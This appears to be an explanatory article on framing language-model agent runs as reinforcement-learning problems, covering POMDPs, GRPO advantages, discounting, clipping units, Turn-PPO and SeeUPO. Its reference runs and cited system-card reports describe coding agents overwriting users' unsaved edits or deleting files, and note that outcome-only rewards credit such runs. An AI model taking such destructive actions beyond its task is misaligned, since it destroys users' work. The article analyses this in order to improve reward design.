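# Treating Language-Model Agent Runs as Reinforcement-Learning Problems

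## The basic idea: an agent run as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A learner acts, its surroundings change, it receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward it will receive in future. The classic applications are games and robots. In recent years researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to language-model agents, which are systems in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, writing text, calling software tools and continuing from the results. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than five hundred works on this combination, which it calls agentic reinforcement learning.

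To apply reinforcement learning to an agent, somebody has to decide what counts as an action, what the agent can observe, when an episode ends and what earns a reward. Nothing in the agent determines these choices. Two teams that choose differently will train or test for different things, even if they start from the same model.

### A coding agent and its harness

A programmer asks a coding agent on their computer to fix a failing test. The agent's language model produces only text, so it cannot open files or run tests itself. The software around it, called the harness, does these things.

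*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder, or a final message for the user, which ends the loop. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

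From here on, a turn means one complete model response, including any tool call, followed by what the environment returns. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the instruction to the stop. Definitions of a turn vary, so a turn count is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. Bolin, for example, counts everything between the user's message and the agent's final reply as a single turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

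In the repair job, the agent might run the failing test in the first turn and get back an error message, then open the file that the message points to in the second. In later turns it edits the code and runs the tests again, and in the last turn it tells the programmer that the test now passes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run, which includes this closing message, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

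### The parts of the decision problem

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model with its sampling settings. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every response it could produce, and the harness receives one response drawn from that distribution. The trajectory is the record of observations and actions. Rewards are numbers attached to steps, and the return is their sum over an episode. An episode is the stretch of interaction treated as one unit, which for now is one run.

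A Markov decision process (MDP) is a decision problem in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of earlier history. Chess comes close, because a player needs to know only the position on the board and a few facts about castling and repetition. The coding agent sees only what its commands print, not the files it hasn't opened or any edits the programmer hasn't saved. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers this case. The true state still drives what happens, but the agent receives only observations that depend on that state.

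In symbols, a POMDP has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$. A transition rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the odds of the next state, an observation rule determines what the agent sees of it, and a reward function gives $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$. The agent acts on its history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, o_t)$, where $o_0$ is the task instruction. Writing $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\tau$ for a trajectory and $T$ for the number of turns, the quantity to maximise is the expected return

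$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose the only reward is a 1 on the last turn. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a run of 12 turns has a return of $0.99^{11} \approx 0.90$, and a run of 40 turns has a return of $0.99^{39} \approx 0.68$. With $\gamma = 1$, delay doesn't reduce the reward, so both returns are 1.

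| Term | Symbol | In the test-repair run |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ | The language model with its sampling settings |
| Action | $a_t$ | One model response, such as a command to run the test |
| Environment | $P$ | The computer, the project, the tools and the harness |
| State | $s_t$ | Every file, process and unsaved edit, seen or unseen |
| Observation | $o_t$ | The instruction, then test output, file contents and error messages |
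| History | $h_t$ | The instruction and everything exchanged since |
| Reward | $r_t$ | 0 on each turn; at the end, 1 if the repair holds |
| Return | $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ | 1 or 0, if $\gamma = 1$ |

Treating a whole response as the action is a choice, since one could instead treat each token (a word fragment that the model generates) as an action. Treating the harness as part of the environment is also a choice. It means that engineers change the decision problem when they shorten the tool output or lower the turn limit, even though the model's weights stay the same.

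Coding benchmarks have a usable definition of "the repair holds". Anthropic explains that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) uses the same kind of reward. It gives 0 or 1 at the end of the episode, based on tests that check the state of the environment and not how the agent got there.

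Papers differ on whether they model an agent run as an MDP or a POMDP. *SAPO* (2026) models an episode as an MDP with a finite number of turns. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) use a POMDP. Any POMDP can be turned into an MDP by treating the full history as the state, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, for example, defines the state before a turn as the instruction plus all earlier actions and observations.

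The policy's input needs to include the history. Zhang and colleagues write that the agent picks its action from the current observation. Taken literally, this would mean that the coding agent at turn 7 could not use the file it opened at turn 2. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the policy as a map from the whole history to a distribution over actions, which fits real agents better. Both Xi and colleagues and Wang and Ammanabrolu assume that the environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. That is reasonable for a text game and roughly right for a test suite, but it fails once a test depends on the network or on timing.

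### One step and many steps

Reinforcement learning came to language models in a much smaller form. The model received one prompt and wrote one response, and a human rater, a learned reward model or an answer checker scored it. Zhang and colleagues express this older setting, which they call preference-based reinforcement fine-tuning, in the same notation as the agent setting. The state space shrinks to a single prompt. The episode has length $T = 1$, no discount applies, and the response leads with certainty to the end. The objective reduces to

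$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[r(a)],$$

the average score of a response. In the agent setting $T$ exceeds 1, the state changes with each action, some actions are tool calls, and rewards can arrive on the way as well as at the end.

The older setting is formally a special case of the newer one, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states. Zhang and colleagues require $\gamma$ to be strictly less than 1 in the agent setting. This restriction is unnecessary for runs that always stop, because a finite sum stays finite without discounting. Xi and colleagues maximise the undiscounted total.

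The two settings differ in whether outside information arrives partway through, and length has little to do with it. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers a maths question still takes one step in this sense. If it had to repair the test in one step, it would have to guess the contents of any file not in the prompt, whereas the agent can open the file and read it. The agent's actions also change the project that its next turn starts from, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the run. At the end, the run may receive only a single score for forty separate decisions.

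The label "multi-turn" doesn't reliably indicate which setting a paper uses. Wang and Ammanabrolu complain that some researchers apply it to single questions with one or two tool calls, so results under the same label are not comparable.

The formalism allows rewards during a run, but many agent papers give one only at the end. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assigns it to the last token the model writes and gives every earlier token zero. The final reward can also measure more than success. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is a weighted sum of task completion, which is the main part, and other criteria such as style or the use of particular tools.

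### Training, evaluation and prediction

The framing has two practical uses. The first is training, which means changing the weights to raise $J(\theta)$. Xi and colleagues trained open models on web navigation, search, games, science experiments and embodied tasks, in which the agent steers a body through its surroundings, and report an average gain of 33.65 points. Wang and Ammanabrolu raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 17% to 88% on simple quests in TextWorld, a text adventure environment.

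Training worked less reliably on software repair. On tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming problems, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.04 to 0.22 when it could make 40 tool calls. With 10 calls and a shorter context, the score stayed at 0.03. These models are small by 2026 standards, so we can't infer much about the largest ones from these results. But the results are good evidence that the training method works, and that the limits set on a run can determine whether it works at all.

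In evaluation, the weights stay fixed and the task is to estimate $J(\theta)$. With a reward of 0 or 1 and no discount, the expected return is the probability of success, so seven passes in ten attempts give an estimate of 0.7. As Anthropic points out, this estimate measures the model and the harness together. Any flaw in the scoring also affects it. For example, on a simulated flight-booking problem, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution, but the evaluation recorded a failure.

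Training makes certain actions more probable in the situations it sampled. A rising training score does not show whether the model will act as if maximising the same reward in other situations, which has to be tested by observing its behaviour there. One therefore cannot assume that working out which actions would maximise the training reward in a new situation will predict what the agent does. Neither practical use of the framing depends on such predictions.

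### Four reference runs

The following four runs of the repair task are invented, with round numbers, so that we can compare ways of scoring on the same cases.

| Run | What happens | Turns | Cost | Bug fixed | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fixes the bug | 12 | $0.40 | Yes | No |
| B | Fixes the bug after a long search, with 20,000 model tokens | 40 | $2.00 | Yes | No |
| C | Fixes the bug but overwrites a user's unsaved work without asking | 8 | $0.25 | Yes | Yes |
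| D | Stops and reports that it cannot fix the bug | 3 | $0.10 | No | No |

With a reward of 1 for a repaired test and 0 otherwise, A, B and C each have a return of 1 and D has a return of 0. The tests do not cover the user's unsaved work, so losing it does not affect the score. A penalty for turns or money spent would not help, because C is the quickest and cheapest of the three repairs and would score higher than A. D gets the same 0 as a run that fails and claims success.

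Run C has real counterparts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits by the user. OpenAI responded by changing the decision problem. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user made conflicting edits, and the model earned a positive reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a combined measure that requires a model to finish a hard task and leave the user's data intact. GPT-5.6 Sol matched its predecessor on that measure but scored slightly lower on avoiding destructive actions alone.

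Deletions still happened in use. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly removed files. Most often, the user had granted full access without a sandbox, and the model deleted the user's home directory while trying to set up a temporary directory. Sottiaux calls it an honest mistake, but a reward that depends only on the tests misses such a loss whether it was accidental or reckless.

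### From scores to updates

A policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's weights so that the expected return rises. To estimate it, one collects trajectories from the current policy and works out, for each action in them, which small changes to the weights would make that action more probable. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the observations. Only the policy's part depends on $\theta$, so the environment's part drops out of the gradient, and nobody needs a mathematical model of the file system. This leaves

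$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right],$$

where the multiplier $A_t$ sets how strongly, and in which direction, the update pushes on each action. In the plainest version, which Xi and colleagues give, the multiplier is the return of the whole trajectory. A success then makes all of its actions more probable, the useless ones included, and a failure with return 0 contributes nothing. Most methods first subtract a baseline, such as the average return on the task. If the baseline does not depend on the action, this leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. The difference is the advantage: how much better an action or trajectory did than the baseline. *R³L* (2026) writes the sum over turns and over the tokens within each turn, so that every token can in principle have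 an advantage of its own.

The group-relative advantage takes its baseline from other runs of the same task. It is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which spares the developer the second network, often as large as the model itself, that the older method PPO typically uses to estimate expected returns. One runs the task $G$ times, obtains returns $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and computes for each run

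$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Suppose A, B, C and D form a group with returns 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A, B and C each have an advantage of about +0.58 and D has about −1.73. Every action in the three repairs gets the same positive multiplier, including the one in C that overwrote the user's work. D's candid report gets a negative multiplier three times as large. Zhang and colleagues warn that estimates from such groups can be noisy and inaccurate, and a run's advantage does depend heavily on the other runs in its group. In a group of only A, B and C, all returns equal the mean, so every numerator is zero and the update does not favor A over C.

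## Choosing what counts as one action

The definitions so far treat one complete model response as one action, so run B, the slow repair, contains 40 actions. A developer could instead count each of the 20,000 tokens the model wrote in that run as an action, or count the whole run as a single action. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), an open-source set of training environments for agents, describes all three conventions.

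| Unit | Actions in run B | What the model has seen when it acts | What follows the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 20,000 | All text so far, including the unfinished response | One more token of text, or a tool's output if the response is complete |
| Turn | 40 | The history up to the last tool output | The next tool output |
| Whole run | 1 | The task instruction | The final score |

If the whole run counts as one action, the problem becomes a contextual bandit. The learner sees a context (the task), takes one action (a complete run) and receives one reward, with no next state to plan for. The record of a run also contains text that tools returned. The model did not choose that text, so training software masks it (leaves it out of the update).

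### When the unit makes no difference

A language model writes response $a_t$ as a sequence of tokens $y_{t,1}, y_{t,2}, \dots$, each with a probability that depends on everything before it. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the response is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_k \log \pi_\theta(y_{t,k} \mid h_t, y_{t,<k}).$$

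For example, if the three tokens in a command have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the command has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Its natural logarithm, −1.02, is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11.

Let $P_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability of the whole run and $A$ the run's final score minus a baseline. Since the environment's part drops out of the gradient, as before,

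$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_t \sum_k A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{t,k} \mid h_t, y_{t,<k}).$$

The left side is the update when the whole run is one action, the middle is the update when each turn is an action, and the right side is the update when each token is an action. The three are equal when the outcome reward is undiscounted, the update uses no learned value estimates, and the runs are sampled from the current weights. Under these conditions, the choice of unit does not affect the plain policy gradient.

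When rewards arrive during a run, a turn-level method usually credits each turn only with later rewards, while a whole-run method also credits it with earlier ones. The earlier rewards are already fixed when the model acts, so they add zero to the gradient on average, as a baseline does. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. If a response's score equals the discounted sum of unobserved token rewards, that score alone is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning one that is right on average over many samples. An estimate based on one score for 20,000 tokens can still be very noisy, so finer rewards may still help.

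### Discounting by turn or by token

A discount factor applies once per action, so its effect depends on what counts as one action. At 0.99 per turn, 40 steps of delay leave $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$ of the final reward. (The earlier figure of 0.68 is for 39 steps, from the first turn to the last.) At 0.99 per token, 20,000 steps leave $0.99^{20{,}000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-88}$, which is effectively zero. Even a token 460 places before the end receives less than 1% of the reward. Run B averages 500 tokens per turn, so almost none of the reward would reach turns before the last.

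Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Turn-PPO*. When they treated each token as an action, they had to keep the discount factor at 1, because even a tiny reduction made training diverge. A discount factor of 0.99 worked well when they used turns as actions instead.

A discount factor of 1 is common for this reason and because it is simple. *GEM* notes that successful token-level training tends to combine it with a single reward for the outcome. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) also assumes it for agents, so the return is just the final result. A factor of 1 removes any preference for faster runs, such as for run A over run B.

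Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the discount factor on a guessing game. A 1.7-billion-parameter model had to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it was told whether the number was larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. With smaller discount factors, the trained model took fewer turns and approached the 5.6 turns they give as optimal. They add that earlier work with GRPO got efficient behaviour by tuning the maximum number of turns instead.

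Liu and colleagues also write that treating the run as one action fixes the discount factor at 1. This is common practice, but the mathematics doesn't require it. A developer can score a successful run of $T$ turns as $0.99^{T-1}$ and use that score as the outcome in GRPO. The discounted objective $J(\theta)$ implies this scoring, because its exact gradient multiplies every turn of a successful run by the same $\gamma^{T-1}$.

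Many implementations instead discount only from the turn in question to the end, so run B's first turn gets a weight of 0.68 and its last gets 1. Liu and colleagues do this, and *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does too, although its stated objective is the plain expected reward. This weighting favours late turns over early ones, which does not follow from the stated objective.

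### Turns as temporally extended actions

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh published a reinforcement-learning theory of actions that last several steps, which they called options. An option has three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. A language-model agent's turn fits this definition well. It can start whenever the harness hands control to the model, its inner policy samples tokens, and it stops when the model ends its response.

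Choosing among options gives a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions varies. If an option $o$ starts after history $h$, lasts $k$ steps and leads to history $h'$, its value is

$$Q(h, o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V(h')\right],$$

where $V(h')$ is the expected return from there on. The exponent $k$ is what the usual turn-level description of an agent leaves out. A factor of 0.99998 per token amounts to about 0.99 over a turn of 500 tokens. Under the semi-Markov formula, a 50-token turn would then cost 0.1% of the later reward and a 2,000-token turn about 4%. The ordinary turn-level formula charges 1% for both.

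The theory doesn't specify whether to measure time in tokens, turns or minutes. These measures can differ widely. For example, a test suite that runs for ten minutes uses no model tokens and only one turn, but it takes a lot of the programmer's time. A developer can use tokens and turns together, since the tokens form one decision process and the turns form a second one built from it. Li and colleagues cite an earlier method, ArCHer, that learns value estimates over turns and updates the policy over tokens. An option can also last longer than a turn, so finding the cause of the bug might take ten turns and count as one decision.

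### Clipping and length normalisation

Generating runs takes a lot of computation, so developers often reuse them for several updates. After the first update, the weights differ from those that produced the run, so the update needs a correction. Even a fresh run may need one. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains that a separate inference engine generates the run and may compute slightly different probabilities from those computed in training. The correction is an importance ratio, which is the action's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when it was sampled.

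PPO and GRPO also clip this ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. An action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update if its ratio exceeds 1.2, as does an action with a negative advantage if its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping has no effect when all ratios equal 1. For this reason, *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the clipped method LOOP without reusing runs, describes its training as effectively the unclipped method RLOO.

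The choice of unit matters once the ratios move away from 1. The ratio for a response is the product of its token ratios, so small changes multiply. Some methods therefore take the geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power of one over the number of tokens. The following invented cases show the effect on a 500-token response with a positive advantage and a ratio limit of 1.2.

| Token ratios | Clipping by token | Clipping by product | Clipping by geometric mean |
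|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.001 | Keeps everything | 1.65: drops the response | 1.001: keeps everything |
| One 1.5, the rest 1 | Drops one token | 1.5: drops the response | 1.0008: keeps everything |

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, which bases clipping on the geometric mean of the token ratios over a whole response. It argues that the unit of clipping should match the unit of reward, and that without the mean's correction for length, a few tokens could change the ratio drastically. *ACLArena* (2026) adopts GSPO for agents because token ratios vary too much over long runs. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) takes the geometric mean over each turn instead.

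The evidence does not favour one unit of action. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) introduced LOOP and trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* describes the token-level variants of LOOP as stronger. In *SeeUPO*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared GSPO with GRPO on two models. With both models, GSPO did worse on AppWorld and better on BFCL v4, a test of tool calls over several turns. They used a clipping limit of 0.2 for every method. GSPO clips a geometric mean over hundreds of tokens, which rarely moves that far from 1, so it probably ran with almost no clipping.

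Developers can also use different units for different parts of the training algorithm. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) trains a search agent with a baseline per run, a loss per token and an importance ratio per sequence. *One Act, Many Masks* (2026) groups comparable responses by what they do when executed. If two responses contain different reasoning but run the same test command, they share one importance ratio.

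Length normalisation changes the update even without clipping. Standard GRPO divides each run's sum over tokens by the number of tokens. With equal advantages, each token in run B then gets a quarter of the weight it would get in a 5,000-token run. Long failed runs therefore get a weaker penalty per token than short ones. *HISPO* (2026) derives the same division for GSPO. If the division happens within each turn, a token in a 20-token command counts a hundred times as much as one in a 2,000-token response.

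### Learned value estimates and Turn-PPO

PPO's second network, the critic, allows the advantage to differ from action to action. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.4 before the coding agent opens the right file and 0.7 afterwards. With no immediate reward and no discounting, opening the file has a one-step advantage of +0.3.

A critic used only as a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, whatever counts as one action. But PPO usually also uses the critic's predictions in place of part of the future return. This reduces noise but adds the critic's errors to the update, so the predictions' accuracy matters at the points where PPO uses them.

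Li and colleagues argue that tokens are a poor unit for a critic in agent runs. Each step within a response adds one token to the history, but when the response ends, a whole block of tool output arrives. They believe this mixture pushes the critic towards averaged predictions. In their method, Turn-PPO, the critic predicts once per turn, after the latest tool output. Turn-PPO gives the entire response one advantage and applies PPO's clipping to the response as a whole.

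They tested it on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The figures are average rewards, and "crash" means training failed.

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
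| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The critic made a larger difference than moving from tokens to turns, since both versions of PPO trained in all three settings where GRPO crashed. On WebShop, Li and colleagues tried removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the penalty for drifting from the original model, and using more varied tasks, but none of these stopped GRPO from crashing. Moving from tokens to turns added 19% and 29% on Sokoban but only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop. Turn-PPO changes both the critic's unit and the clipping unit, so we can't tell from the results which change helped.

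### The argument that it is reinforcement learning in name only

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) object to the usual token-level description of language-model training, in which each state is the prompt plus the model's earlier tokens and each action deterministically appends a token. The only reward comes at the end, and the method spreads it evenly over all tokens. They conclude that the generated tokens together form one arm of a contextual bandit, and that GRPO then amounts to a form of supervised fine-tuning.

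The second conclusion rests on a short derivation. They drop GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model and assume that no ratio reaches the clipping limits. Since every token in a response has the same advantage, it moves outside the sum over tokens. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate $p$ in the group, there are only two possible advantages:

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

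GRPO therefore raises the log-probability of successful responses with one weight and lowers that of failures with another. At $p = 0.75$ the weights are +0.58 and −1.73, as computed earlier for runs A to D. Supervised fine-tuning also raises the log-probability of chosen texts. Samineni and colleagues compare GRPO with filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. In this method, the model repeatedly generates responses, a checker sorts them into successes and failures, and training raises the log-probability of the successes and lowers that of the failures with equal weight.

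GRPO and the filtered method performed similarly on most tests, but not all. Their scores were close on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 78.2% with GRPO and 76.4% with the filtered method, and Qwen3-8B scored 92.1% and 91.5%. On Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 71.4% with GRPO and 65.9% with the filtered method. The filtered method did much better when Llama-3.2-3B was trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH-500 problems, scoring 49.4% compared with 34.0% for GRPO.

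The label matters less than the title suggests. The filtered method generates fresh examples from the current model and pushes down its failures, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not do. If successes and failures get equal weight, the method is the plain policy gradient with a score of +1 for success and −1 for failure, so it could equally be called reinforcement learning. The useful finding is that GRPO's particular weights often contribute little on these tasks.

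All the tests used single prompts without tools. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) formalizes this setting as one in which the observation stays fixed at the prompt while the model writes. Once a tool returns an error message, the history contains information that the model did not write and could not predict with certainty, so the first assumption of *RL in Name Only?* fails.

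Suppose the first test run can print one of four error messages, each of which calls for a different edit. If the messages are equally likely, an agent that must choose an edit before seeing the message succeeds a quarter of the time. An agent that reads the message first can always succeed. To describe this second agent as pulling a single bandit arm, we have to define an arm as a plan that assigns an edit to each message, and there are $4^4 = 256$ such plans. We can rewrite any finite decision problem this way, but doing so hides how much the agent gains by observing before it acts.

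The GRPO derivation also applies to runs with tools, because it assumes only a 0-or-1 reward, one advantage for the whole run, and probability ratios within the clipping limits. When tool outputs are masked, GRPO still raises the probability of the model's text in successful runs and lowers it in failed ones. So although a tool-using agent faces a sequential problem, GRPO, a common way to train it, assigns credit as if the whole run were one action.

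How much this hurts performance depends on the task. When Liu and colleagues compared algorithms, GRPO did reasonably well on single-turn reasoning problems but fell behind on multi-turn games that reward individual turns. However, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome rewards alone can be enough on AppWorld.

### SeeUPO and the order of updates

Hu and colleagues try to keep the simplicity of a bandit while treating turns as separate decisions. They start from a flaw in combining group-relative advantages with clipping. The group average estimates the chance of success at the start of the task. Suppose that chance is 0.5, and finding the bug raises it to 0.9. If the run succeeds, every later turn gets an advantage of 0.5 before any division by the standard deviation, while a baseline that reflected the new chance would give only 0.1. The extra 0.4 averages out in the plain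 policy gradient, but it may not with clipping, which removes some terms and keeps others.

SeeUPO treats each turn as a separate virtual agent, and all the agents share the final reward. In each round of training, it updates the last turn first and works backwards. If the update makes the last response 1.1 times as probable, SeeUPO multiplies the run's advantage by 1.1, for example from 0.50 to 0.55, before updating the preceding turn. The update to each earlier turn therefore takes the improved later turns into account. Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the best policy in their idealised model.

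The experiments comparing SeeUPO with GRPO, PPO and GSPO used two 14-billion-parameter models, trained on AppWorld and BFCL v4 with at most ten steps per run. Averaged over both benchmarks and four attempts per task, Qwen3-14B scored 60.8% with SeeUPO, 42.4% with GRPO, 39.4% with PPO and 39.3% with GSPO. For Qwen2.5-14B, the scores were 53.1%, 40.9%, 42.8% and 37.4%. SeeUPO took about 1.5 times as long per training step as the other methods.

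The order of updates mattered. On AppWorld, Qwen3-14B scored 63.6% with backward updates, 56.1% with forward updates and 33.3% with a random order. The scaling of the advantages mattered about as much. When Hu and colleagues left out normalisation across the training batch, the AppWorld score fell to 39.9%, close to GRPO's 40.4%, so the backward order alone does not explain the AppWorld gain. On BFCL v4, the unnormalised version still beat GRPO, by 54.3% to 44.5%.

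The convergence proof also describes a simpler agent than the one being trained. Each virtual agent in the proof acts on the initial task and the earlier responses, with no separate term for tool outputs. The task and responses determine the history only if the tools are deterministic. The theory also requires a separate policy for each turn, whereas a language model uses the same weights throughout, so an update for turn 10 can change its behavior in turn 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that a large model has enough capacity to behave differently in different turns, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

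## Deciding what the state is and what the agent sees of it

The proof for SeeUPO assumes that the task and the model's earlier responses contain everything relevant to the next decision. A real harness also gives the model tool outputs, but in a long run it may shorten, summarise or delete them. By turn 30, the model may be working from a page of notes about a project with thousands of files. Papers use "state" for the project, the record of the run and the notes, although the theory treats them very differently.

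### Four meanings of "state"

| Meaning | In the test-repair task | Markov property |
|---|---|---|
| World state | Files, processes, servers, and the user's unsaved edits and intentions | Yes, if it includes everything that affects what happens next |
| Full history | The instruction and every response and tool output so far | Yes |
| Context | The text that the model receives before its next response | Yes while it equals the full history, usually not once the harness removes text |
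| Summary | Notes that the model wrote to replace older text | Usually not |

The world state has the Markov property by definition. If a web server blocks the agent after 100 requests, the number of requests so far belongs to the state, and a description without it is not Markov.

The full history has the Markov property because each history contains all the earlier ones, so knowing them separately adds no information. But the history grows with every turn, so it never repeats within a run, and a learner cannot average over several visits to the same one.

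The model acts on its context. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) uses the term "agent state" for whatever an agent keeps and bases its actions on. It gives a fixed window of recent observations as a simple example of an agent state that can lack the Markov property. If the error message that explains the bug drops out of the window, the remaining text and the full history no longer give the same probabilities for the next command's output.

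Predicting a run requires knowing the agent state as well as the world state. Even with identical files, an agent that has just read an error message will type a different command from one that hasn't. Under a fixed policy, the world state and the agent state together are Markov. A developer who wants to pause a run and resume it later therefore has to save both the computer's contents and the model's context.

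### Belief states

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied methods from operations research to agents that cannot see the world state. The classical approach replaces the growing history with a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible world states given everything observed so far. If the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

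$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s P(s', o \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''}\sum_s P(s'', o \mid s, a)\, b(s)}.$$

Suppose the bug is equally likely to be in the date parser or the database code. The agent runs the test and gets a date error, which appears with probability 0.9 if the parser is at fault and 0.3 if the database code is. Multiplying each probability by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.15, so the probability that the parser is at fault rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If the location of the bug is all that matters, the same next action is best after any history that leads to this belief.

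The belief state is a perfect summary of the history, because it determines the expected reward of each action and the agent can update it without looking back. In some cases, Kaelbling and colleagues could turn a POMDP's solution into a controller with finite memory.

Nobody computes a belief state for a software repository, because there are too many possible states. If the agent knew everything except which of 100 files contained faults, it would still have $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$ combinations to consider. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller noted in 1999 that computing or even representing a full belief state is intractable for large problems. Updating the belief state also requires $P$, the probability that each possible version of the project would print each possible message. On the live web, other people change pages during the run, and nobody can list the possible states. The policy gradient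 avoids this difficulty because the environment's probabilities drop out of the formula.

A language model may not be able to work out the relevant parts of the world state from the full history alone. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, cannot reliably solve certain POMDPs, including ones that require the agent to track whether it has seen an even or odd number of ones. The proof covers networks that turn a history directly into an action, so it does not settle what language-model agents can do. An agent can get around the limit by writing a running tally into its context, though the model may not use the tally even when it is there.

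### Acting on an imperfect summary

Let $z_t$ be the agent state at turn $t$. A rule $\phi$ updates it after each turn: $z_{t+1} = \phi(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. If $\phi$ appends the new text, $z_t$ is the full history. The rule can also drop the oldest text or call a model to write a summary. Using a model to write the summary makes the update partly random.

Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which an agent loses nothing by acting on $z_t$ instead of the history $h_t$:

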